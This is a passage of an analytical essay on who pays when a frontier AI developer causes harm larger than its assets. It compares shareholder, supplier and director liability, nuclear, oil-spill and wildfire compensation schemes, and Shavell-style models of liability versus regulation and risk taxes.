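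For a company like Anthropic, the order of payment matters most in accidents it could almost afford. In the earlier example, victims of a $100 billion accident received only half of what they were owed because suppliers had claims too. If victims were paid first, they would receive the full amount. After a $5 trillion accident, paying victims first would raise their total only from about $189 billion to $200 billion.

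### Suppliers, licensees and users of open models

The table gives a simplified account of when American law already reaches the people and companies around a developer. The details vary by state.

| Possible payer | When it may have to pay victims |
|---|---|
| Ordinary shareholder | Almost never, beyond losing the investment |
| Parent company | If it abused the separation from its subsidiary or carried out the harmful activity itself |
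| Lender | If it took part in running the business |
| Cloud or chip supplier | If it was careless itself, knowingly helped cause the harm or, in some cases, sold a defective product |
| Company that takes over a start-up's technology | If it continues the old business or the deal cheated creditors |
| Company that uses an open-weight model | If its own use of the model caused the harm and the ordinary liability rules apply |

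Amazon and Google both supply computing to Anthropic, and each owns about 9 per cent of the company. Under Hansmann and Kraakman's rule, each would owe about $436 billion of the $4.8 trillion left unpaid after a $5 trillion accident. If both paid, the reachable assets would rise to about $1.07 trillion and the developer's care to about 3.6. Under current law, they would lose their investments and whatever Anthropic owed them for computing, but owning shares would not make them liable for the unpaid damages.

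A cloud company takes on more legal risk when it sells access to the model to its own customers. American product liability law can make every commercial seller of a defective product pay for injuries, but courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product. In 2025, a federal judge in the Character.AI litigation let Megan Garcia pursue claims that Google had supplied a component and knowingly helped the start-up. The parties later settled, so no court made a final ruling on those claims.

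A licensing deal like Google's with Character.AI can also let the larger company avoid the start-up's debts. A company that merges with a start-up takes on its debts, while one that buys only its assets usually does not. Hansmann and Kraakman note that some state courts make an exception when the buyer continues the seller's product line. That exception is harder to apply to a non-exclusive licence, because the start-up still exists and owns the technology.

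If the start-up receives a fair price, its creditors are no worse off until it pays the money out to shareholders. Courts can order shareholders to return a payment that left the company insolvent, but in many states creditors have only about four years to sue. People whom the old product injures later may find that the start-up has no money left, and the larger company's liability for its own new products would not help them.

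Publishers of open-weight models have fewer partners that victims can sue. If the publisher is poor or abroad, victims might sue a domestic company that sold access to the model or built it into a product. Hansmann and Kraakman suggest a similar remedy for spills from oil tankers whose owners are poor: making the companies that produce or receive the oil liable as well. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so there may be no seller to sue, and a criminal who uses the model for an attack is unlikely to be able to pay for the harm.

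### Directors, managers and prison

Even a company that can pay for every accident may not be able to make its staff careful enough. *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability* (Shavell, 1997) gives the example of a nuclear plant operator who could earn $50,000 elsewhere but could cause hundreds of millions of dollars of harm. Because the usual punishment for a mistake is dismissal, the company might pay him $70,000 so that he has more to lose. A wage of $120,000 might be better for society, but the company pays less because it counts the extra wage as a cost, while for society the wage only moves money from the company to the employee.

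Making directors personally pay the company's unpaid damages would have a similar limit, since few have even 1 per cent of $200 billion. Hansmann and Kraakman expect many would resign or spend too much on safety. A company might also offer a very high salary to a manager with few assets who would take the risk. Directors can now be liable for wrongs they personally take part in, but not merely because they hold office. Shareholders can sue directors who ignored serious dangers, though insurance often pays. Boeing's directors settled such a lawsuit over the 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million in 2021, and their insurers covered it.

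Prison deters people who have no money, and they cannot pass a sentence on to an insurer. Shavell notes that criminal penalties for employees can improve their behaviour when dismissal is too weak a threat. But prosecutors must usually prove a guilty state of mind, such as recklessness, so criminal law loses strict liability's main advantage. In *United States v Park* (1975), however, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who was fined $250 over rats in a food warehouse, under a law that did not require proof that he had intended any wrong.

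The threat of prison is also weak if it depends on a rare accident. Suppose skipping a safety test would earn an executive a $5 million bonus but raise the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point. If he would pay $50 million to avoid prison, and would go to prison only after a catastrophe, skipping the test adds an expected cost of just $500,000, so he skips it. If skipping the test is itself a crime, and prosecutors catch one offender in five, the expected cost is $10 million, so he runs the test.

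A penalty for the dangerous act can therefore deter even acts that risk extinction, because the state can impose it before the catastrophe happens. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that criminal penalties may be necessary for serious offences that are hard to detect, but think them far too costly as a general substitute for the company's own liability. Lawmakers would also have to decide in advance which tests to require, a choice that strict liability was supposed to leave to the developer.

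## How have nuclear power, oil and electricity handled harms too large to pay for?

Nuclear operators, oil companies and electric utilities can also cause more harm than they can pay for. Lawmakers have responded with compulsory insurance, industry pools, liability caps and public money, usually in combination. The table lists six accidents that tested these arrangements.

| Accident | Limit on liability | Cover required beforehand | Loss to others | Who paid |
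|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear plant, 1979 | $560 million | All the insurance the market offered | $71 million, including legal costs | Insurers |
| *Prestige* oil tanker, 2002 | About €172 million, including an industry fund | Insurance up to the shipowner's own limit | About €1.5 billion | Mostly the Spanish state |
| Deepwater Horizon oil well, 2010 | $75 million for damages, none for clean-up | At most $150 million | About $65 billion, including fines | Mostly BP |
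| Fukushima nuclear plant, 2011 | None | 120 billion yen | More than 11.5 trillion yen | A state-backed fund, which the industry is repaying |
| California wildfires, 2017–18 | None | No fixed amount | Settlements of $25.5 billion | PG&E, though many victims received only part of their losses |
| Eaton wildfire, 2025 | A cap on what the utility must repay to a state fund | $1 billion before the fund pays | Possibly more than the fund holds | The utility's insurance, then the fund |

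### American nuclear power

In the 1950s, American companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants if a single accident could bankrupt them. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which guarantees some money for victims and limits what the industry must pay. Two layers of coverage pay for damage outside the plant (Congressional Research Service, *Price-Anderson Act*, 2025).

The operator must first buy as much liability insurance as the market offers, currently $500 million per site. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $165.9 million with a surcharge. The two layers together provide about $16.3 billion, which is the cap on the industry's total liability for one accident.

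Owners pay nothing into the second layer until an accident happens, and then no more than $24.7 million a year per reactor. Collecting the full amount would therefore take more than six years. To pay victims sooner, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can ask Congress to advance the money.

The Act also channels liability to the operator, so the operator's cover pays for the harm, whoever was at fault. Victims can still sue a company that supplied a faulty valve, but the cover protects the supplier too. After a severe release of radiation, the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* allows the NRC to make operators give up the defence that they were not at fault, and liability is then strict in practice.

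The shared layer does little to make any one operator careful. A company whose only reactor melted down would contribute $165.9 million, about 1 per cent of the total, which is the same amount the owner of a reactor that had run perfectly would pay.

Operators have more to fear from damage to their own plants than from liability. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs (NRC, *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*), while cleaning up the reactor cost about $973 million (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, *The Price-Anderson Act*, 2021). The risk of such a loss gives operators a strong reason to prevent a meltdown, but much less reason to limit the harm outside the plant once one has begun. The NRC therefore licenses and inspects every reactor, and can shut it down, rather than relying on liability.

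Victims depend on Congress for compensation above the cap. Congress has promised to take whatever action it considers necessary, and could tax the nuclear industry to pay for it, but the Act does not guarantee a source of money. Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy. Supporters reply that payment is more certain, and perhaps faster, than through ordinary lawsuits.

### How large is the subsidy?

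A liability cap saves operators the cost of insuring against harm above it. Economists call this saving an implied subsidy. Nobody sells full insurance for a nuclear accident, so economists estimate what it would cost. The table gives three estimates for the United States, in millions of dollars per reactor per year.

| Estimate | With the $560 million cap | With a later, higher cap |
|---|---|---|
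| Dubin and Rothwell | 60 | 22 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | 13.3 | 2.3 |
| Congressional Budget Office | – | 0.6 |

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, fitted a curve to the premium for the first $160 million of insurance and the NRC's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. They used the curve to estimate how likely accidents of every size were, and then calculated the expected harm above the liability cap.

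*Capping Environmental Liability* found that Dubin and Rothwell's calculation rested on a misreading of the insurance contract. They had assumed that the insurer paid only if the total damage was below $160 million, but it pays the first $160 million of any accident, however large. Since every large accident therefore costs the insurer $160 million, the low premium, about $280,000 a year after the insurer's overheads, implies that large accidents are rare. Under Dubin and Rothwell's assumption, large accidents cost the insurer nothing, so the premium could not show how often they happen. Correcting the mistake reduced the estimates by a factor of four to ten.

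The corrected figures are still very uncertain. Heyes and Liston-Heyes applied the same method to a Canadian reactor, using a range of expert opinions about the worst possible accident. The implied subsidy ranged from C$0.67 million to C$208 million a year.

The results are also odd. Making the worst accident ten times larger, at C$100 billion instead of C$10 billion, raises the subsidy about elevenfold, but making it ten times more likely raises the subsidy by only about a tenth. The reason may be the fitting method, which multiplies the curve's two errors together and aims for a product close to one, so a curve that is a thousand times too high on one measure and a thousand times too low on the other would pass.

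The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* estimated the subsidy from government studies of accident risk instead of from premiums. It estimated that an accident causing $500 billion of damage would happen three times in 100 million years, and put the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year. But multiplying that damage by its yearly probability gives only $15,000, so the published estimate must include something else or contain an error. The office warned against treating the estimate as precise.

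These disagreements are about a technology that engineers had studied for decades. A regulator that wanted to charge AI developers for the harm above a cap would have much less evidence to work from.

### Fukushima

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2024) describes a nuclear operator's liability under Japan's 1961 Compensation Act as strict, exclusive and unlimited. "Exclusive" means that victims can claim only from the operator, so General Electric, which designed the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, was not liable to victims of the accident there.

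In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the plant, and three reactors melted down. The Act excuses an operator after an exceptionally grave natural disaster, but the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), did not use this defence. The law had required it to hold financial security of 120 billion yen for the site. By April 2025 it had paid about 11.55 trillion yen in compensation, according to TEPCO's *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025). That is more than three times the company's stock market value just before the accident.

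Almost all the money came through the state. TEPCO (2026) reports receiving 188.9 billion yen under its indemnity contract with the government and 11,546.6 billion yen in grants from a state-backed compensation body that parliament created in 2011. The government lends money to that body, and TEPCO and other nuclear operators repay the government through yearly contributions. Their customers pay part of these contributions through their electricity bills. The state also took control of TEPCO in 2012.

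Unlimited liability therefore did not ensure that TEPCO could pay, but it kept the company legally responsible for the whole debt, which it may be repaying for decades. Japan's utilities have asked for a cap on liability, with the state paying anything above it. The government kept unlimited liability because, as the industry body JAIF explains, residents near nuclear plants would find it hard to accept a company that escaped full responsibility.

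The threat of unlimited liability also did not lead TEPCO to build a higher sea wall. In 2008, its staff calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could strike the plant, far above the height it was designed to withstand. The company asked for further study instead of building new defences. TEPCO could lose no more than it owned, and under the 1961 Act the state had already promised aid if damages exceeded the required security. Both facts would have weakened TEPCO's incentive to act, although one accident is not enough to prove that they caused the delay.

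Regulation also failed. The nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary investigation blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Japan then created an independent regulator.

Shareholders also sued TEPCO's former managers. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four of them to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, more than any individual could pay, but a higher court overturned the order in 2025.

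An accident like Fukushima could exceed the American cap on liability. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap would be $47.8 billion for an accident involving three reactors at one site. It cites media reports that damages to the public from Fukushima have exceeded $90 billion.

### Oil tankers and Deepwater Horizon

After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The act makes the owners and operators of ships and offshore wells strictly liable for spills, usually up to a cap.

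A tanker can't use American ports unless the Coast Guard has certified that its owner can pay up to the liability cap, usually through insurance. For a large double-hulled tanker, the cap is roughly $2,500 per gross ton, or $250 million for a ship of 100,000 gross tons. Victims can claim for losses above the cap from a federal fund financed mainly by a tax on oil.

Most other countries follow international treaties with a similar structure. The shipowner's insurance pays first, then a fund financed by companies that receive oil by sea. This makes the oil industry pay for spills by shipowners who may own nothing but one old ship. But when the *Prestige* broke up off Spain in 2002, the treaties provided only about €172 million for damage that Spanish courts later put at roughly €1.5 billion. Many countries have since joined a further fund that raises the total to about $1 billion.

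Large oil spills from tankers fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s, according to the International Tanker Owners Pollution Federation, an industry body that advises on spills. Liability can't explain the whole decline, because governments also required double hulls and inspected ships more strictly.

The rules were much weaker for offshore wells. When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers, the well's operator, BP, had to pay the whole cost of removing the oil. But the Oil Pollution Act capped its liability for other damage at $75 million, unless it had been grossly negligent or had broken a safety rule. The law also didn't require any offshore operator to prove that it could pay more than $150 million.

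BP promised not to rely on the liability cap, and within two months it agreed with the White House to set up a $20 billion compensation fund. A federal judge later found that BP had been grossly negligent, so the cap would not have protected it. By 2018 the company put its total cost at about $65 billion, although much of that was for clean-up and fines, which the cap did not cover.

Few companies could have paid so much. BP was worth about $180 billion before the accident, and it raised money by selling oil fields and suspending its dividend. Its settlement with the federal and state governments spread payments over more than 15 years, while it kept earning money from its other wells. A small driller with the same well would have gone bankrupt, leaving most of the loss with the victims and the public.

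The case also shows the limits of the remedies in the last three sections, because BP could pay and was still grossly negligent. The federal agency that supervised offshore drilling also collected royalties from it, which gave the agency a reason to encourage production. After the accident, the government separated the two jobs and tightened the rules for wells.

### California's wildfires

California's electric utilities are liable for fires their equipment causes, even if they were not careless. The rule comes from the state constitution, which requires compensation when a public project takes or damages private property. Courts apply it to private utilities partly on the theory that a utility can spread the cost among its customers. But the state regulator decides what customers must pay. In 2017 it refused to let San Diego Gas & Electric pass on $379 million in costs from earlier fires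 because the company had managed its equipment badly. The utilities complained that they faced strict liability with no assurance that they could pass on the cost.

In November 2018 a worn hook failed on a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) transmission line, starting the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E also faced claims from fires in 2017. The company was worth about $25 billion just before the Camp Fire, but its shares lost most of their value within weeks. In January 2019 it filed for bankruptcy, estimating its possible wildfire liabilities at more than $30 billion. Its insurance for the year of the Camp Fire covered about $1.4 billion.

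PG&E settled the claims for $25.5 billion, including $13.5 billion for individual victims and $11 billion for insurers that had already paid their customers. The victims' trust received half of its funding in PG&E shares, so compensation for people who had lost their homes in fires the company caused depended partly on its share price. The trust has paid victims about 70 per cent of what it decided they were owed.

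Millions of people needed PG&E's electricity, so closing the company was never realistic. It kept operating throughout the bankruptcy, and its old shareholders kept part of the company.

California created a wildfire fund in 2019 to prevent another such bankruptcy. The fund was designed to hold about $21 billion, half from the utilities' shareholders and half from their customers. A utility pays the first $1 billion of claims in a year, mostly through insurance, and the fund pays the rest. If the regulator finds that the utility acted imprudently, the utility must repay the fund, up to a cap based on the size of its network. The cap applies only if the utility has a state safety certificate and did not consciously disregard safety.

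The certificate gives utilities a reason to satisfy the regulator before a fire starts. But once a careless utility's costs reach the cap, it pays nothing extra for a larger fire.

In January 2025 the Eaton Fire destroyed more than 9,000 buildings in and around Altadena, near Los Angeles, and killed 19 people. Southern California Edison has acknowledged that one of its disused transmission lines may have started it. If the line did start the fire, the company would have to repay the fund no more than roughly $4 billion, unless it lost the cap. Officials warned that claims from this fire could use up the whole fund. In September 2025 California approved another $18 billion, again split between shareholders and customers.

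California lawmakers had to enlarge the state's wildfire fund only about six years after they created it. They had set aside too little, even though fires happen often enough for insurers and regulators to study them.

### Would the nuclear model suit AI?

Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that governments should treat frontier AI developers much as they treat nuclear operators. The developer alone would be liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, even if it was not careless. It would have to insure against that liability.

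Trout gives several reasons for the cap. Bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays, so a cap set well above its assets, together with compulsory insurance, would make more money available than there is now. Without a cap, insurers would charge prohibitive premiums or refuse to sell cover. He also thinks a cap much above about $200 billion would reduce AI development without making developers more careful.

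Trout's last claim, that care stops rising, is doubtful, and he offers no data for it. In the running example, the firm's spending on care keeps rising as its potential loss grows beyond $200 billion. That result depends on an invented formula, but it is at least as plausible as Trout's claim. Developers have also grown since he wrote. A $200 billion cap would now be about equal to Anthropic's reachable assets rather than well above them, and insurers could supply only about a tenth of that sum.

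Developers could provide the rest through a shared pool like the nuclear one, but theirs would have far fewer members. Suppose five developers agreed to split every payment equally, up to a total of $200 billion per accident. Each could owe up to $40 billion for an accident, about 240 times the most a reactor owner can owe. The firm in the running example would pay only $40 billion for its own accident, so it would spend nothing on care unless the other members could inspect it or charge it more for carelessness.

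The payments might be hard to collect too. After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors, including those that were not involved in the accident. If an AI accident led governments to switch off every similar model, the other developers would lose their income just when victims needed them to pay.

Trout's best argument from nuclear power is that both insurers and utilities supervise the plants. A single group of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, provides all American nuclear liability insurance. It employs engineers to inspect plants and can pay for safety research without helping a competitor. The utilities also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares what it learns. According to Trout, when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute got its top executives removed by sending the warnings to the company's board and the NRC.

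Frontier AI developers might also police one another, since a disaster at one would damage them all. But most American utilities had local monopolies when they founded the institute, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, and sharing details of how a model works or fails could help a rival.

The analogy is weakest on four other points.

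Insurers charge more when they know less about a risk. The average American nuclear site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of liability cover, or 0.2 per cent of the maximum payout. The insurers Trout later consulted suggested 6 to 10 per cent for catastrophic AI cover, a rate around 30 to 45 times as high, though part of the difference may reflect a greater danger.

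The United States has 94 operating reactors at known sites, and it is usually clear which one caused a radiation leak. AI models run in many places at once, and Hugging Face could not at first tell whose system had attacked it. Making only the developer liable would spare victims from having to sue a long chain of companies, but it would also remove much of the incentive for businesses to use the model carefully. Trout cites research suggesting that developers are usually best placed to prevent accidents as systems become more autonomous, but that is less true of open-weight models, which other people can modify.

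Even the $500 billion nuclear accident that the Congressional Budget Office considered is a tenth the size of the AI accident in the running example. A reactor accident can make a region uninhabitable, but there are still courts and taxpayers elsewhere to compensate the victims. Trout limits this proposal to catastrophes that insurers could cover and deals with the rest separately.

A nuclear operator must prove that it has the required insurance to get a licence, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor that seems unsafe even if it has harmed no one. An American AI developer needs no comparable licence to train or release a model. Trout says that his scheme would not replace regulation, and expects it to help governments regulate by revealing risks and safer designs. But nuclear power had a regulator from the start, so Congress could cap liability knowing that operators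 also had to obey the regulator's rules.

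## Does regulation do better when the developer cannot pay?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a power company to make a reactor safer, no matter how little money the company would have left after a meltdown. Regulation applies before an accident, so it doesn't depend on what victims could collect afterwards. But officials have to know what to require, and strict liability was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

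### When liability works better than rules

Two papers by Shavell set out the standard economic comparison. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) identifies four factors that should decide between them:

- **Knowledge of the risk.** Liability lets firms choose their own precautions, so it works better when they understand the risk better than officials do.
- **Ability to pay.** Regulation has the advantage when the harm could exceed a firm's assets.
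- **The chance of a lawsuit.** Regulation also has the advantage when victims might never sue, for example because they can't tell who harmed them.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts have work to do only after harm occurs, while inspectors need paying every year.

Shavell thinks the law roughly follows this pattern. Liability suits an accident like a man cutting down a tree that hits his neighbour's garage, because everyone knows who did it, he can probably pay, and no agency could know much about that particular tree. But officials know how to pasteurise milk safely, and a hotel fire or a burst dam can easily ruin the owner, so governments regulate dairies, hotels and dams. Shavell adds that interest groups influence these choices.

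Frontier AI shares a feature with each group. Developers know more about their models than regulators do, which favours liability, but they could cause far more harm than they could pay for, which favours regulation. The choice therefore depends on whether regulators' limited knowledge is a bigger problem than developers' inability to pay.

### One standard for two developers

Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), weighs these two problems against each other. In the model, each firm knows how much harm it could cause, but the regulator knows only how the possible harm varies across the industry, so it sets one standard of care for all firms. The best single standard is the right level of care for a firm posing the average harm. Safer firms then spend too much on care and more dangerous firms spend too little.

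Suppose two developers each have the accident probability from the running example, *p(x) = 0.02/(1 + x)*. One could cause $500 billion of harm and the other $5 trillion, but the regulator doesn't know which is which. The average harm is $2.75 trillion, so the best single standard requires each developer to spend $6.4 billion a year. The table gives yearly amounts in billions of dollars.

| Arrangement | Care, safer developer | Care, more dangerous developer | Average cost to society |
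|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, both can pay in full | 2.2 | 9 | 12.2 |
| One standard for both | 6.4 | 6.4 | 13.8 |
| Strict liability, each has assets of 200 | 1 | 1 | 28.5 |
| One standard plus strict liability, each has assets of 200 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 13.8 |

If both developers could pay for the harm they cause, liability would do better than regulation, because each would use its own knowledge to choose the right level of care. The regulator's ignorance would cost society an average of $1.6 billion a year per developer. But if each has only $200 billion, both spend $1 billion on care, and the more dangerous developer has no financial reason to act on what it knows about its own risk.

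Adding liability to the standard doesn't make either developer more careful. Each one spends the higher of what the standard requires and what its fear of liability makes worthwhile. Here the standard requires 6.4, and liability alone would lead them to spend only 1. Shavell proves more generally that once firms' incentives to take care are weak enough, the best standard is the same with or without liability, and no firm does more than the standard requires.

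The regulator doesn't need to be very accurate. In this example, any standard between 1 and 26.5 costs society less than liability alone, so the regulator could overestimate or underestimate the average harm by a factor of nearly 14 and still do better. It could also choose many of the wrong precautions. If only a quarter of the required spending had any effect, the average cost to society would be about 27.5, still slightly below the 28.5 under liability alone. These margins come from an invented formula, and a very strict standard would also shut down some worthwhile work. But they suggest that a regulator can be badly wrong and still do better than liability alone when the firm can pay for only 4 per cent of the harm.

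Liability overtakes the single standard once each developer has about $1.6 trillion to lose. That is roughly Anthropic's whole market value in early December.

Administrative costs are unlikely to change the result, because the standard saves society an average of $14.7 billion a year per developer.

The regulator also has to enforce the standard, but it can do so while the firm still has money. A developer with $200 billion would save about $4 billion a year by spending $1 billion on care instead of $6.4 billion, after subtracting the extra damages it would expect to pay. If inspectors caught violations one year in five, a fine of about $20 billion would remove that gain, and the developer could pay it. A start-up couldn't pay such a fine, but the regulator could order it to stop.

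### When a standard and liability work better together

Adding liability to a standard helps when firms have enough to lose. Suppose both developers could pay in full, but victims could trace the harm to them only half the time. Liability alone would lead the safer developer to spend 1.2 on care and the more dangerous one 6.1. Adding a standard of 2.2 would correct the safer developer's spending and leave the other's unchanged. The average cost to society would be 12.8 with both, compared with 13.0 under liability alone and 13.8 under the best standard alone. The regulator can set a low standard because liability makes the more dangerous developer exceed it.

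In Shavell's example, each firm could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If regulation is the only control, the best standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. If firms also face liability, have assets of $80,000 and expect victims to sue nine times in ten, the best standard falls to $70. If they have $60,000 and expect a lawsuit only half the time, the best standard is again $86.12 and liability adds nothing. Liability can therefore have no effect on care even when a firm could pay for most of the harm.

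Uncertainty about the law is another reason to combine liability and regulation. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) argue in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* that such uncertainty makes negligence alone inefficient, and that regulation can correct this. The best regulatory standard is lower when negligence also applies than when regulation is used alone. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found that the argument needed one further assumption, which they considered mild.

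Suppose a firm could pay for the whole $5 trillion accident, but doesn't know whether a court would require care of 4 or 14. The two are equally likely, so the court's standard averages 9, which is the best level of care. The firm could spend 14 and owe nothing, but it does slightly better by spending 6.1 and expecting to pay for half its accidents. A regulatory minimum of 8 would bring its care close to the best level. A minimum above 9 would make the firm raise its care to 14, because that would then cost less than spending the minimum and risking damages.

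This reason for a lower standard does not apply to the firm with $200 billion. It would spend 1 on care whichever standard the court applied, so the regulator should require the full 9.

A standard can also help when the developer can pay for everything, if officials understand the danger better than the developer does. Shavell extends his model to this case, which can arise, for instance, when the information is too technical to pass on easily. With AI, a government might have secret intelligence about terrorists who want to use a model to build weapons. If a developer that could pay for a $5 trillion accident thought the risk was a tenth of its true size, it would spend only 2.2 on care, and the yearly cost to society would be about 34 instead of 19.

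### Rules don't price the activity

A safety standard makes a developer pay for precautions but not for the harm that remains. Under the standard of 6.4 with liability added, the developer with $200 billion expects to pay about 0.5 a year in damages, so it goes ahead whenever the benefit exceeds about 7. The cost to society at that level of care is 7.8 for the safer developer and 19.9 for the more dangerous one. If the activity is worth 10 to each of them, both go ahead, although the more dangerous one causes society a net loss of 9.9.

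This is still better than liability alone, under which either developer would enter for any benefit above 3. But the standard can also keep out work that should go ahead. If the activity is worth 6 to the safer developer, society would gain from letting that developer operate with the care that suits it, at a total cost of 5.3. Under the standard, operating would cost the developer 6.4, so it stays out.

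A regulator could refuse permission to the more dangerous developer, but then it would have to judge whether a project's benefits exceed its risks, as well as which precautions are worthwhile. A tax on risk would leave the developer to weigh the benefits against the risks.

### Taxing the risk before an accident

A risk tax, like Trout's proposed premium for extinction risk, charges a developer each year for the expected harm that remains after its precautions. If officials knew how dangerous each developer was and could observe its care, the tax would work as well as full insurance from an insurer that can observe care. The more dangerous developer would then spend 9 on care and enter only if the benefit exceeded 19.

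If officials can't tell the two developers apart, they can base the tax on the average harm. Both developers then spend 6.4 on care, the same as under the single standard, but they also pay 7.4 in tax for the remaining risk, for a total of 13.8. If the activity is worth 10 to each, neither goes ahead. That avoids the loss of 9.9 from the more dangerous developer but gives up a gain of 2.2 from the safer one.

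Shavell points out that a tax is harder to set than a damages award, because a court adds up harm that has already happened, while officials setting a tax have to forecast it. Weil prefers liability to a tax for AI for the same reason. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman compared taxes on pollution with direct limits and found that neither was always better, since officials can get either one wrong.

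Officials could tax something easier to measure, such as the computing power used to train a model. That would discourage large training runs but give a developer no reason to make a given run safer. A tax based on the developer's own safety tests would let the developer lower its bill by not looking for dangers. To avoid this, officials could start with a high tax and reduce it when outside testers confirm that the safeguards work.

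### Should liability or regulation come first for AI?

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, argue that tort law should have a useful but secondary role. They would probably choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one. But the United States had little regulation of frontier AI when they wrote, and it was unclear whether Congress would pass any. They thought lawsuits could fill the gap until it did.

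They would keep liability alongside regulation. Courts usually treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, so the threat of damages gives developers another reason to obey the rules. Liability can also encourage precautions that the rules do not require. But liability cannot make a company take proper care to avoid harms larger than it could pay for. They add that judges sometimes find ways to reduce liability for very large harms because they consider such liability unfair or bad for society.

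Weil replies that liability should be the main tool, with regulation filling its gaps. He argues that officials will misjudge some rules, so regulation will sacrifice more innovation than liability would for the same reduction in risk. He accepts that some rules would clearly be worthwhile, but expects developers who face liability to do what those rules require anyway.

That doesn't hold for a developer that can't pay. The firm in the running example spends $1 billion on care and has a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $5 trillion accident. Spending another $1 billion would reduce the expected harm by about $17 billion, so a rule requiring it would easily be worthwhile. But the firm would save only $0.67 billion in expected damages, so it wouldn't spend the money unless required to. Weil proposes adding punitive damages for smaller accidents, which would work only if enough of those accidents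 happen and the courts allow the awards.

He also rejects nuclear power as a model for AI. He thinks the strict rules that followed a 1974 reform almost entirely stopped the growth of American nuclear power. He also argues that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to do that for an AI system of unlimited ability. In his view, no rules short of a worldwide ban on models above a certain level could guarantee safety.

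This is a good argument against a fixed list of precautions, but it also weakens the case for liability. If the developer doesn't know how to make the system safe either, its main option is to delay or cancel the release. That is a decision about activity level, and limited assets distort those decisions too.

The two sides are closer on insurance. Weil would require developers to hold more insurance as their models became more dangerous, unless they had enough capital to cover the risk themselves. A developer that could not convince an insurer or its investors would not be allowed to deploy the model. He calls this "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and advance regulation. As under a licensing scheme, a developer would need permission before release, but it would come from private companies. The largest insurance policies cover only a small part of a $5 trillion accident, so an insurer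 would have much less reason than a public regulator to refuse.

Ramakrishnan extended the case for regulation in 2026. He would require developers to investigate the dangers of their models, and give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do so properly. This requires less knowledge than writing a list of precautions, because a regulator can judge whether a developer has looked hard enough without knowing in advance how a model might fail.

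He also points out that liability can make a developer more reckless after an accident. Suppose a firm with $200 billion has caused $300 billion of harm, but the court has not yet ruled. Its owners can expect to lose everything. If the firm rushes out a new model with a one in five chance of earning $250 billion, they have the same chance of keeping $150 billion after paying for the harm. A second disaster would cost them nothing more. Bankers call this kind of bet "gambling for resurrection". A regulator with the power to stop new releases could prevent such a release while the lawsuit continued.

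### Which of the regulator's weaknesses also affect liability?

#### Knowledge

Courts awarding compensation under strict liability need to know less than regulators, but this advantage largely disappears for harm the developer can't pay for. Punitive damages, insurance premiums and risk taxes can charge the developer for some of that harm, but all three require someone to estimate the risk.

Courts may also struggle to find independent experts. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of AI developers founded many of the leading organisations that test models for dangerous abilities. Some of these founders may still own shares in their old companies, and the organisations depend on developers for access to models. A regulator would rely on many of the same experts, but a law could let the regulator demand access to models before anyone was harmed, whereas victims usually have to sue before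 they can make a developer hand over evidence.

Courts are not necessarily faster either. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that a case can take years or decades to reach a final judgment, and that the parties settle most viable claims before then, so judges get few chances to clarify the law. Weil replies that legislatures should set the liability rules in advance. That would make the rules clear sooner, but a legislature that can pass such rules could also create a regulator.

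#### Political pressure

Liability has a real advantage over regulation because a company can influence one agency more easily than many courts in different states. An agency also makes decisions every year and may need the industry's cooperation, while a liability statute is most exposed to lobbying when legislators write or amend it. The agencies that supervised Fukushima and offshore drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, for example, both had reasons to promote the industries they regulated.

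But industry groups have also campaigned for decades to limit tort liability. Weil's proposals for compulsory insurance and broader punitive damages would probably need new statutes, so developers could lobby against them too.

#### Following the letter of the rules

A developer can train a model to pass a required test without making it safer in ways the test does not measure. Liability discourages this because, by default, obeying the rules is only evidence of reasonable care under negligence and is no defence under strict liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore warn against automatically protecting developers that follow the rules from liability. Such protection would give developers less reason to do more than the rules require, and could lock in the industry's safety practices before people understand the risks well.

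Removing that protection would make little difference to how much care the developer takes against the largest accidents, since liability doesn't lead the firm with $200 billion to take more care than a standard of 6.4 requires. Removing it matters more for smaller accidents that the developer could pay for. Regulators can therefore concentrate on catastrophes and leave more of the ordinary risks to the courts.

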